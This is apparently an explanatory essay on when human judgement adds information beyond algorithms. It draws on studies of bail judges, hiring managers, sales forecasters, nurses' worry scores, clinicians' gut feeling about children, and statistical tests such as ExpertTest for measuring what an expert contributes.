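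The two conditions test whether an intuition reflects real skill, but a skilled intuition may still not improve on a formula. An environment regular enough for a person to learn is often regular enough for a statistical method to learn too, and Kahneman and Klein accept that experienced clinicians may beat novices and still lose to a simple model. An expert can add something only if the formula leaves out some of the cues the expert uses, or uses them badly. A firefighter in a burning building can hear and feel things that no one has entered into a database, but a psychiatrist reading the same test profile as a computer has no such advantage.

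### Judges who overrule an algorithm

American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 of these judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, based mainly on age, criminal history and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges were free to override it, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

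A judge can depart from the algorithm by being stricter while agreeing about who is riskier than whom, or by thinking the algorithm has ranked the defendants wrongly. To isolate the second kind of disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

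This was hard to answer because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. But judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant had gone free. They repeated this for groups of defendants with risk scores below different cutoffs.

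On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at their own release rate. About 69% appeared to do worse than if they had picked at random whom to release. The 69% figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have offended or missed court if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The gap between the two is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate.

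The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and luck does not seem to explain why. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had no more years of experience. Police work was the only background characteristic clearly linked to performance, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

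The judges did differ in how they used information outside the algorithm. They generally decided before the hearing, so little of this information could have come from a defendant's manner in court. Most of it was in the written report, which included a description of the alleged offence, the defendant's housing and any concerns noted by court staff. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, much as Goldberg had modelled clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, so whatever they added was mostly noise. The better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that they added something useful.

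The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also reacted more strongly to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. A defendant's finances plausibly matter when a judge sets cash bail, so this fits the idea that the better judges looked for facts relevant to the outcome.

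The researchers could not measure each judge's skill precisely, so they put every judge whose estimated probability of underperforming the algorithm was below 90% in the "high-skill" group. Some of those judges probably did underperform it. Because the comparisons are between judges who were likely to be poor and judges who may have been good, the explanations for the differences are suggestive at best.

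A judge's decision may also reflect something other than the judge's beliefs. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more likely in borderline cases. Albright finds this consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, who could presumably point to it if a release went badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, though they had not learned anything new about the defendants. Misconduct barely changed, so public scrutiny affected how often judges overruled the algorithm without making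 them better at choosing when to do it.

### Hiring managers and sales planners

Hiring managers meet the candidates, so they may be able to improve on a test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test was introduced covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

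The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so early departures were expensive. The ratings helped predict tenure. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. An early draft of *Discretion in Hiring* estimates that introducing the test lengthened tenure by about 15%.

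Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, these workers were also no more productive, so the managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for better performance.

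The data do not include job offers, which weakens the finding somewhat. A manager who offered a job to every green applicant, was turned down, and then hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. The study also compares managers rather than individual decisions, so some exceptions may have been excellent even among managers whose exceptions did harm overall.

People have a better chance of improving on a formula in sales forecasting. In many companies, software predicts demand for each product from past sales, and a planner then adjusts the number. Robert Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Planners often know about events that past sales cannot show, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a large customer.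 They also find out within weeks how much the company sold.

The average concealed a large difference by size. Larger adjustments tended to improve the forecast, while small ones often made it worse. An adjustment reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the correction needed. If the software predicts 1,000 units and the company sells 1,100, any increase of less than 200 brings the forecast closer. A small adjustment seldom overshoots by that much, so the ones that do damage mostly go in the wrong direction, as one would expect when planners tinker with a number because it looks slightly off. A planner who changes a forecast by 40% probably has a reason. But planners wouldn't necessarily improve their forecasts by making every change bigger, since size is useful only as a sign that they have a reason.

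Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism. People in a business usually want sales to rise, so a planner may raise a forecast out of hope or because a sales team is pressing for it. Lowering a forecast goes against what most colleagues want to hear, so a planner is less likely to do it without evidence.

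### What makes an override useful

In courts, hiring and sales, overrides seem to help when they rest on specific facts that the formula lacks and that strongly predict the outcome. Access to such facts is not enough. The weaker judges had the same reports as the better ones, and hiring managers had interviews, yet their overrides did harm on average because both groups reacted to details that felt informative but predicted little.

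Feedback helps explain why planners do better than judges. A planner always learns what the company sold and can compare that with the software's forecast. A judge who jails someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and so gets almost no evidence about unnecessary detentions. A hiring manager never sees how a rejected green applicant would have done. Judges and hiring managers can therefore repeat a mistake for years without finding out, which may be why the judges' experience made no difference.

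An override that the person had other reasons to want, such as a higher sales forecast or a detention just before an election, is weaker evidence than one that goes against their interest. A planner who wants a higher forecast might well raise it even if sales were going to stay flat, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is closer to 1.

The value of an override also depends on the formula. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points-based score with a machine-learning model using the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. When a model makes better use of its data, a person can correct fewer of its mistakes by reading the same data differently. The person can then improve on the model mainly by knowing something that wasn't in its data, or by knowing what has changed in the world since its developers last trained it.

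Some overrides look like errors only because the score leaves out what the person was trying to achieve. Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that aren't part of the measure. The bail study largely avoids this problem because the law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Its results also held up when the researchers tried other definitions of misconduct and looked at racial fairness. In a hospital or a school, where the aims are broader, a person may agree with the formula's prediction and still have good reason to depart from it.

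## What do nurses' worry and doctors' gut feeling add to hospital data?

Ward nurses are better placed than judges or hiring managers to know something that a formula misses. They watch the same patients for hours, notice things that nobody charts, and usually find out within days whether a patient they feared for got worse. Many hospitals also use an early warning score, a formula that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and flags patients who may be deteriorating. Researchers can therefore test whether a nurse's worry or a doctor's gut feeling predicts what happens next, and whether it predicts anything that the recorded data do not.

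### Nurses who scored their worry

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses in four hospital units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of every shift and again whenever their worry changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and 169 emergencies: 86 calls to a rapid response team, 76 transfers to intensive care and 7 resuscitations.

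High scores were rare and informative. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of going to intensive care. A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer in the next 24 hours, which raised the chance to 2.6%. A score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4 and raised it to 5.8%. Because the starting chance was so low, even patients with the highest score usually stayed on the ward.

The number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. If a high score is correct only when the patient is transferred to intensive care, about 97 in 100 high scores were false alarms. But a patient can deteriorate and then recover on the ward because someone acted in time. Three clinicians therefore reviewed 492 occasions when a nurse had given a 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked a doctor or other prescriber to come. The reviewers did not see the score. In 380 cases (77%), at least two agreed that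 the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a bedside assessment. The other 112 counted as false alarms, about one for every 280 patient-shifts. Nurses in their first year were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for other nurses. The review covered only patients whom a nurse had flagged, so these figures leave out deteriorations that the nurses missed.

These results measure how well worry predicts by itself. The nurses knew their patients' vital signs, and the study did not compare their worry with a warning score in the same patients. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that some of the accuracy must come from something other than vital signs, because worry did better than most published warning scores. They measure accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome got a higher score than one who does not, where 0.5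 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Worry reached 0.92 for transfers to intensive care, but the published scores were tested on other patients, who may have been harder to tell apart.

A nurse's worry can also help cause the events it predicts. When nurses raised a score to 4, they called a prescriber 98% of the time, and 63% of scores of 4 were followed by a rapid response call within 24 hours. Nurses' worry is the most common reason for calling the team, so the 63% partly reflects nurses acting on their own worry. Transfer to intensive care is a better test because other people have to agree to it, though a nurse's call may still start the process.

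*From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites a more direct comparison from hospital wards. Nurses' worry alone predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for a score based on vital signs. Adding indicators of worry to that score raised its AUROC to 0.91.

### Worry inferred from the record

Scoring every patient takes nurses' time. A system called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), infers nurses' worry from records they already keep. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The system counts how often nurses record vital signs, separately for usual and unusual hours, and ignores the values. It also counts comments typed beside a reading, scheduled medicines withheld, as-needed medicines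 given, and notes written. From the notes it extracts 21 topics, such as an abnormal mental state or a general concern.

An extra blood pressure check in the middle of the night suggests that the nurse saw a reason for it, while a check that hospital rules require is little evidence of the nurse's opinion. We can learn from the nurse's choice to do an extra check, much as we can learn from a speaker's choice to say "half full" rather than "half empty".

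A patient's blood oxygen may look normal only because the nurse keeps turning up the supply of extra oxygen. Nurses told the researchers that they typically add a comment in this situation to alert the doctor. The comment is a sign that the patient is getting worse, which a formula based only on the blood oxygen level would miss.

CONCERN rates each patient green, yellow or red. The researchers tested how well the ratings predicted the first of any of these events: death, cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care, rapid response call or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). At any given moment, a red patient's risk of such an event was 13.3 times that of a green patient (the hazard ratio). When the researchers put CONCERN into one model with two standard scores based on vital signs, the hazard ratio for a red rating fell to 6.7. High scores on the two standard scales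 had ratios of only 1.7 and 1.6.

So CONCERN contained information that the two scores did not. The fall from 13.3 to 6.7 would also be expected if some of the nurses' concern came from abnormal vital signs. But the model reduced each vital-sign score to three levels, which discarded detail that might have narrowed the gap between the scores and CONCERN. The outcome also included rapid response calls and transfers, which nurses help to start.

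### The trial of CONCERN

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested whether showing the rating to care teams helps patients. They randomised 74 hospital units rather than individual patients (cluster randomisation). In 37 units, nurses and prescribers saw the rating as a coloured icon in their patient lists, while the other 37 provided usual care. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays in four hospitals between 2020 and 2022.

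After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, patients in the units with the icon had a 35.6% lower risk of death. NEJM Clinician gives the absolute death rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the icon units spent an average of 158 hours in hospital, compared with 173 in the other units. They also had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, but their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

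The extra transfers fit the idea that the icon made teams act sooner. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page lists a follow-up analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, in which patients from units with the icon died less often. This is weak support, because the icon may have led teams to transfer patients who were less ill, which would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if the transfers helped nobody.

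The analysis followed each patient only to the first bad event, so the main result does not count deaths that came after sepsis or an unplanned transfer. More transfers could therefore have lowered the number of counted deaths without saving anyone. But the extra transfers are too few to explain the whole difference in deaths. After adjusting for the unequal size of the groups, the units with the icon had about 58 more first-event transfers than expected and about 133 fewer first-event deaths.

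Even if its results are accurate, the trial can't show how much nurses' signals add to vital signs. It compared teams that saw a rating with teams that did not, and no group saw a rating based on vital signs alone. Some of the benefit may have come from a visible prompt to look at the patient again, which another score could also have provided, and some from doctors learning about a worry the nurse already had. Either effect would be a good reason to use the system, but neither would mean that nurses' signals improved the prediction.

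### Nurses' signals and vital signs in one model

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients from 208 American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest at least 12 hours ahead. They compared a standard score based on vital signs and alertness, a model that used only how often nurses had recorded observations, and a model that used both kinds of data.

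Their main measure was the F-measure, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alarm goes off. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only when both precision and recall are high. About 2.7% of the patients in each of the study's test samples deteriorated, so an alarm for every patient would have perfect recall but an F1 score of only 0.05. The table converts the study's figures into approximate numbers for 10,000 patients, of whom 270 deteriorate.

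| Data used | Alarms | Correct alarms | False alarms | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical data alone | 540 | 65 | 475 | 0.16 |
| Nurse signals alone | 327 | 62 | 265 | 0.19 |
| Both | 291 | 76 | 215 | 0.25 |

The F-measures are averages over 100 random samples, so they differ slightly from values calculated from the other columns. The combined model caught 11 more deteriorating patients than the model using clinical data alone and raised less than half as many false alarms, but it still missed 194 of the 270.

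The comparison was uneven because the clinical score used standard points and a fixed cut-off, while the researchers fitted the other two models to the data. Some of the rise from 0.16 to 0.25 may therefore come from the fitting. A fairer test would fit a model to the clinical data alone before adding the nurses' signals. The rise from 0.19 to 0.25 is easier to interpret because both models were fitted, but it measures what clinical data add to the nurses' signals, not what those signals add to clinical data.

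The timing of the data may also have made prediction easier than it would be on a real unit. For patients who survived, the data came from the day or so before discharge, when most would have been recovering and nurses would have had less reason to check on them. In intensive care, frequent checks may reflect a doctor's orders as much as a nurse's worry.

### Predictions in intensive care

Researchers can ask clinicians what they expect instead of inferring it from their habits. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in five Philadelphia intensive care units in 2013 and 2014. Doctors and nurses made yes-or-no predictions for each patient, including whether the patient would be alive in six months, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers compared a model built from objective variables, such as earlier illnesses and a standard severity score, with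 one that also included the clinicians' predictions and confidence. The second model was significantly better at predicting death in hospital, death within six months, and whether patients would return to where they had lived before.

This study comes closer than the other hospital studies to measuring added information, because both models included the objective variables. The predictions may have been self-fulfilling, since a doctor who expects a patient to die may recommend withdrawing life support. But doctors predicted only 29 of the 69 in-hospital deaths for which they gave a forecast, which limits how much of the result this effect could explain.

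Doctors' predictions were more accurate when they felt confident, although confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. For death within six months, the doctors' AUROC was 0.76 overall, 0.90 when they felt confident and 0.70 when they did not. But the confident predictions may not have added more to the model than the others. Doctors may have felt sure about patients whose test results already made the outcome clear, and the model would have been right in those cases too.

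The skill also varied with the question. Doctors were much worse at predicting whether survivors would think and remember normally, and nurses did no better than chance. Experience may also matter less than expected. *The simple observational critical care studies* collected forecasts within three hours of admission and found no significant difference in accuracy between students, nurses and physicians, so the signs they used seem to have been visible even to people with little training.

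### Gut feeling about sick children

The most careful negative result comes from family medicine. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) studied 8,394 children in England who saw a doctor or nurse about a cough and a respiratory infection. The clinician recorded the child's symptoms and examination findings on a form, then answered whether "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". Clinicians said yes for 20% of the children.

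Of the children who prompted a gut feeling, 1.8% were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.47. After the researchers adjusted for the child's age, symptoms and examination findings, the odds ratio fell to 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). The drop was mainly due to wheezing and recession, where the skin pulls in around the ribs as a child struggles to breathe.

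Clinicians had the gut feeling about 38% of the children who were later admitted and 20% of those who were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. For someone who has already read the completed form, the ratio is close to 1, so the feeling adds little information.

Among children with similar symptoms and signs, clinicians were far more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital when they had a gut feeling. The antibiotics might have prevented some admissions and so hidden a real link between the feeling and admission, although Turnbull and colleagues cite evidence against this. The referrals should have made the link look stronger, since they made admission more likely. With only 78 admissions, the study can't rule out a moderate link, but it found no sign of a strong one.

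In Belgium, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, looked at whether doctors still felt that something was wrong with children whose illness they had assessed as not serious. According to Pulse, a news site for doctors, 0.2% of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection such as meningitis or sepsis, and doctors were over 25 times more likely to have recorded a gut feeling about them than about the others.

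That 0.2% was only six children. Acting on the feeling could have caught two of them, with 44 false alarms, or 22 for each child caught. Many parents would accept that ratio for meningitis. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of missed cases it would catch runs from 4% to 100%, so acting on the feeling might catch almost none of them or all of them.

The strongest contextual factor behind the Belgian doctors' gut feelings was the parents' concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before, which raised the odds of a gut feeling 36-fold. Parents have seen the child's earlier fevers, so their concern plausibly gave the doctor private information secondhand. But in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, the same concern was of little use for predicting serious bacterial infection. Gut feeling was also of limited use,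 especially from junior doctors, though a clinician's sense that the illness would pass did predict that the child had no such infection.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how much of what clinicians observe is already in the data. The English form recorded their observations as structured data, with 49 symptoms and signs that included what the clinician heard through a stethoscope, so gut feeling could add little. The clinical score in Wan and colleagues' study uses five measurements and leaves out most of what a nurse can see. An AI should therefore give a clinician's worry more weight when it has only the vital signs than when it also has the examination findings.

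The likelihood ratio also depends on how often clinicians report the feeling. If they have a gut feeling about 20% of the children who turn out to be fine, the ratio can't exceed 5, even if they also have it about every child who is seriously ill. The Belgian doctors had the feeling about only 1.3% of the children who turned out to be fine, so a ratio above 25 was possible. Turnbull and colleagues tried a similar definition by looking at children the clinician had rated as mildly ill. They found no clear link with admission, but the interval of 0.38 to 4.13 is too wide to rule one out. They were also predicting something different, since their admissions included croup and tonsillitis as well as the dangerous infections the Belgian study counted.

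Ward nurses also have a better chance than family doctors to learn from their judgments. They regularly see patients deteriorate and soon find out what happened, which helps them develop reliable intuition. When a family doctor judges a child's illness to be mild, the child has a serious infection in roughly 1 in 500 cases, and the doctor may not hear about it. In the English study, more experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues caution that experience did not make their gut feelings more accurate.

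Judgement seems to add more to forecasts of the next few hours than to forecasts of the next month. Martin-Loeches and Cai report that the tone of nursing notes barely improved predictions of death within 30 days, raising the AUROC of a model based on a severity score from 0.81 to 0.82. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* describes a model that read the short messages staff send during routine care. It predicted deterioration within 3 to 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best common warning score. Some of those messages expressed worry and others just reported a low blood pressure, so the model was using facts as well as judgements. An AI that reads the whole record would also take in both, including much of the nurse's worry, so asking the nurse would help mainly with what nobody had written down.

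## How can one test whether a person's judgement adds information?

Several of the hospital studies put a clinician's judgement and the recorded data into one regression and checked whether the judgement still predicted the outcome. This works only if the regression uses the data well. Suppose risk climbs steeply once blood pressure falls below a certain level, but the regression assumes a straight line. A nurse who worries about those patients will then appear to add information, even though the blood pressure readings already contained it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that does not depend on choosing the right formula.

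### Why comparing accuracy does not work

The obvious test is to see whether the expert or the algorithm makes better predictions. Alur and colleagues use a simple model to show why this fails. The outcome Y is

Y = X + U + noise

Here X stands for the recorded features and U for something that only the expert observes. The two are unrelated. An algorithm that has only X can do no better than predict X. The expert responds to both X and U, but crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative:

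expert's judgement = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

The sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. In this invented example, X is 4 or −4, U is 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally likely, and there is no noise. The last column adds another expert, who cannot observe U and responds only to the sign of X.

| X | U | Outcome | Algorithm | Expert who observes U | Expert who does not |
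|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| −4 | −1 | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean squared error | | | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The expert who observes U has nine times the algorithm's error, but anyone who knows both X and this expert's judgement can work out the outcome exactly. When X is 4, a judgement of 2 means the outcome is 5, and a judgement of 0 means it is 3. The expert who doesn't observe U gives a judgement of 1 in both cases, which adds no information.

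Accuracy hardly distinguishes the two experts, and correcting their scale favours the wrong one. Multiplying each expert's judgements by whatever number fits best reduces the error to 4.5 for the expert who observes U and to 1 for the other, who now looks far more accurate despite having nothing to add.

### Swapping judgements between matched cases

The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may refute. Here the claim is that the outcome and the judgement are independent given the features:

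outcome ⊥ judgement | X

In terms of Bayes' rule, this means every judgement the expert might give has a likelihood ratio of 1 for someone who already has the record. If the data refute this, the judgement contains information that no algorithm restricted to X can supply, because any such algorithm must treat cases with the same X alike.

An expert who only reads X better than the current algorithm does not count as adding information in this test, because everything the expert used was already in X. To count that contribution too, one can replace X with the algorithm's prediction. The test then shows whether the judgement adds anything to that prediction, either through a better reading of X or through information outside it.

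Alur and colleagues call their procedure ExpertTest. It has five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements and leave the features and outcomes where they are.
3. Calculate the error of the judgements in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of shuffled datasets with a lower error than the real one, counting ties as half.

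That share is very nearly the p-value, which is the probability that the expert would have done at least this well by luck if the null hypothesis were true.

Suppose two patients have the same record, and one of them deteriorates. A doctor who knows only what is in the record is equally likely to worry about either patient, so swapping the doctor's judgements of them doesn't change the error on average. If the doctor noticed something that isn't in the record, swapping the judgements tends to assign the worry to the wrong patient, which increases the error.

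The logic is exact only when the features in each pair match exactly. If a pair consists of a patient aged 60 and one aged 80, a swap may raise the error just because the doctor took age into account. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but also means including worse matches. Alur and colleagues put an upper limit on the extra risk of a false positive. This limit grows with the number of pairs and with how differently the expert would treat the two cases in the worst-matched pair. When every match is exact, there is no extra risk.

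### Doctors and patients with bleeding

The 2023 study applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23, and guidelines allow doctors to send home patients who score 0 or 1.

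The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
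| Doctors | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' decisions were much less accurate than the rule that admits patients with a score above 7. Much of this gap reflects the doctors' caution. They admitted many patients unnecessarily, but they almost never sent home a patient who went on to have an adverse outcome. The rule would have sent home more than a quarter of those patients.

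The matched pairs gave a different result. A swap can change the number of errors only if the two patients differed both in whether they were admitted and in whether they had an adverse outcome. Of 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, 44 differed in both ways. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome and sent the other home, so swapping increased the number of errors. In the other 2, swapping reduced it. If the doctors had known nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, they would have had an even chance of being right in each of the 44 pairs, and the probability of their being right in at least 42 would have been less than one in ten billion.

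Caution can't explain this result. A doctor who admitted 86% of patients at random would be wrong in these pairs as often as right. It also doesn't matter how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary admission, because each harmful swap creates one of each.

The study does not show what the doctors had noticed. They may have noticed, for example, that a patient was taking blood-thinning medicine, which makes bleeding more dangerous but is not part of the score. Only some hospital records list it. The doctors' judgement might therefore add less for an AI that reads the whole record than it adds to the nine-fact score.

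Admission may also have made an adverse outcome more likely to be recorded, because only patients in hospital could have an urgent procedure there. The bias is reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because patients wrongly sent home often come back. But a patient whose bleeding stopped at home still counts as correctly discharged, even if the specialist would have operated, and the researchers could not see returns to hospitals outside the system. This bias may have contributed to some of the 42 pairs, but it would have to account for a great many of them to overturn the finding.

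### Cases that no model can separate

Exact matches are often scarce. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found that the nine facts divided 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups with identical profiles, most containing only a handful of people. With groups that small, one can show that doctors add information on average, but not which patients they add it for. When the data include X-rays or written notes, no two cases match exactly.

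Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that are algorithmically indistinguishable. They choose a class of models, such as eight particular programs or all small decision trees, and sort the cases into groups within which no model in the class predicts much. Formally, a group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

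|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that within the group, no model's predictions covary with the outcome by more than a small amount, α. Knowing which group a case belongs to may be very informative, but once we know it, the models' predictions add little. If the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome within the group, it adds information that the models do not.

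To use that contribution, the researchers fit a separate regression in each group, predicting the outcome from the expert's judgement J with a straight line, γ + βJ. Where the judgement is unrelated to the outcome, β is zero and the method ignores the expert. Their main theorem compares this line with any model f in the class. For outcomes and judgements between 0 and 1, in every group k,

E_k[(Y − γ_k − β_k J)²] + 4 Cov_k(Y, J)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

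E_k is the average over the group. In words, the line's squared error is lower than that of every model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between outcome and judgement, to within 2α.

The proof starts with a model that predicts the group's average for everyone in a group. Its error is the variance of Y, and no model can improve on it by more than 2α. Fitting a line to the judgement J lowers that error by Cov²/Var(J). The judgement lies between 0 and 1, so its variance, Var(J), is at most 1/4 and the reduction is at least 4 Cov².

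The theorem applies to the 1,000 patients with identical records, 10% of whom had lung clots. Every model must give them all the same prediction, so α is 0 and a model's lowest possible squared error is 0.09. Doctors suspected a clot in 19.5% of the patients, and 6% had a clot that their doctor suspected. The covariance is 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.195, or 0.0405, so the theorem guarantees that using the doctors' judgement can reduce the error by at least 0.0066. The actual reduction is 0.0104, which brings the error to about 0.08.

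Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models for detecting a collapsed or partly collapsed lung. They took the majority view of five radiologists as the truth and compared the models with three other radiologists. Overall, neither group was detectably better. But all eight models answered yes on 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, so none of them could separate the patients in this group who had the condition from those who did not. The radiologists could partly separate them. One correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients without the condition while still detecting 84.0% of the collapsed lungs.

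These percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without. The radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients and wrongly cleared 17, so replacing the models' answers with the radiologist's would have raised accuracy only from 71.6% to 72.3%. The judgement was still informative. When the radiologist said yes, the chance of a collapsed lung rose from 72% to 79%. When the radiologist said no, it fell to 49%, which was a good reason to doubt the diagnosis but a poor reason to reverse it.

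The radiologists had no information beyond the X-ray, so their contribution came from reading the image differently. Some of that contribution may reflect habits they shared with the five colleagues whose opinions were used as the correct answers. The comparison also used the models' yes-or-no answers, and graded probabilities might have separated some of these patients.

In another of the paper's tests, people looked at photographs of teams who had tried an "escape the room" puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their spread of ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But among photographs to which the algorithm gave similar scores, the human guesses still predicted who had escaped, so they contained information that the algorithm's scores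 did not.

Added information does not always improve predictions by much. In the 2024 analysis of the bleeding patients, the researchers sorted patients into seven groups that small decision trees could not usefully divide further. The doctors' decisions still predicted adverse outcomes within groups. But when they added those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients, the mean squared error fell only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the yes-or-no decisions conveyed little, since doctors admitted 86% of patients, including both those they were barely worried about and those who alarmed them.

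### What one source is worth given another

Whether a judgement is worth having also depends on the decision it would inform. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how each source relates to the outcome. Let R(D) be the average payoff this decision-maker could achieve from source D alone. The value of a new source V to someone who already has D is then

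value of V given D = R(D and V) − R(D)

If D is the AI's prediction and V is the doctor's judgement, the measure gives how much information the judgement adds to the prediction. Swapping D and V gives how much the prediction adds to the judgement.

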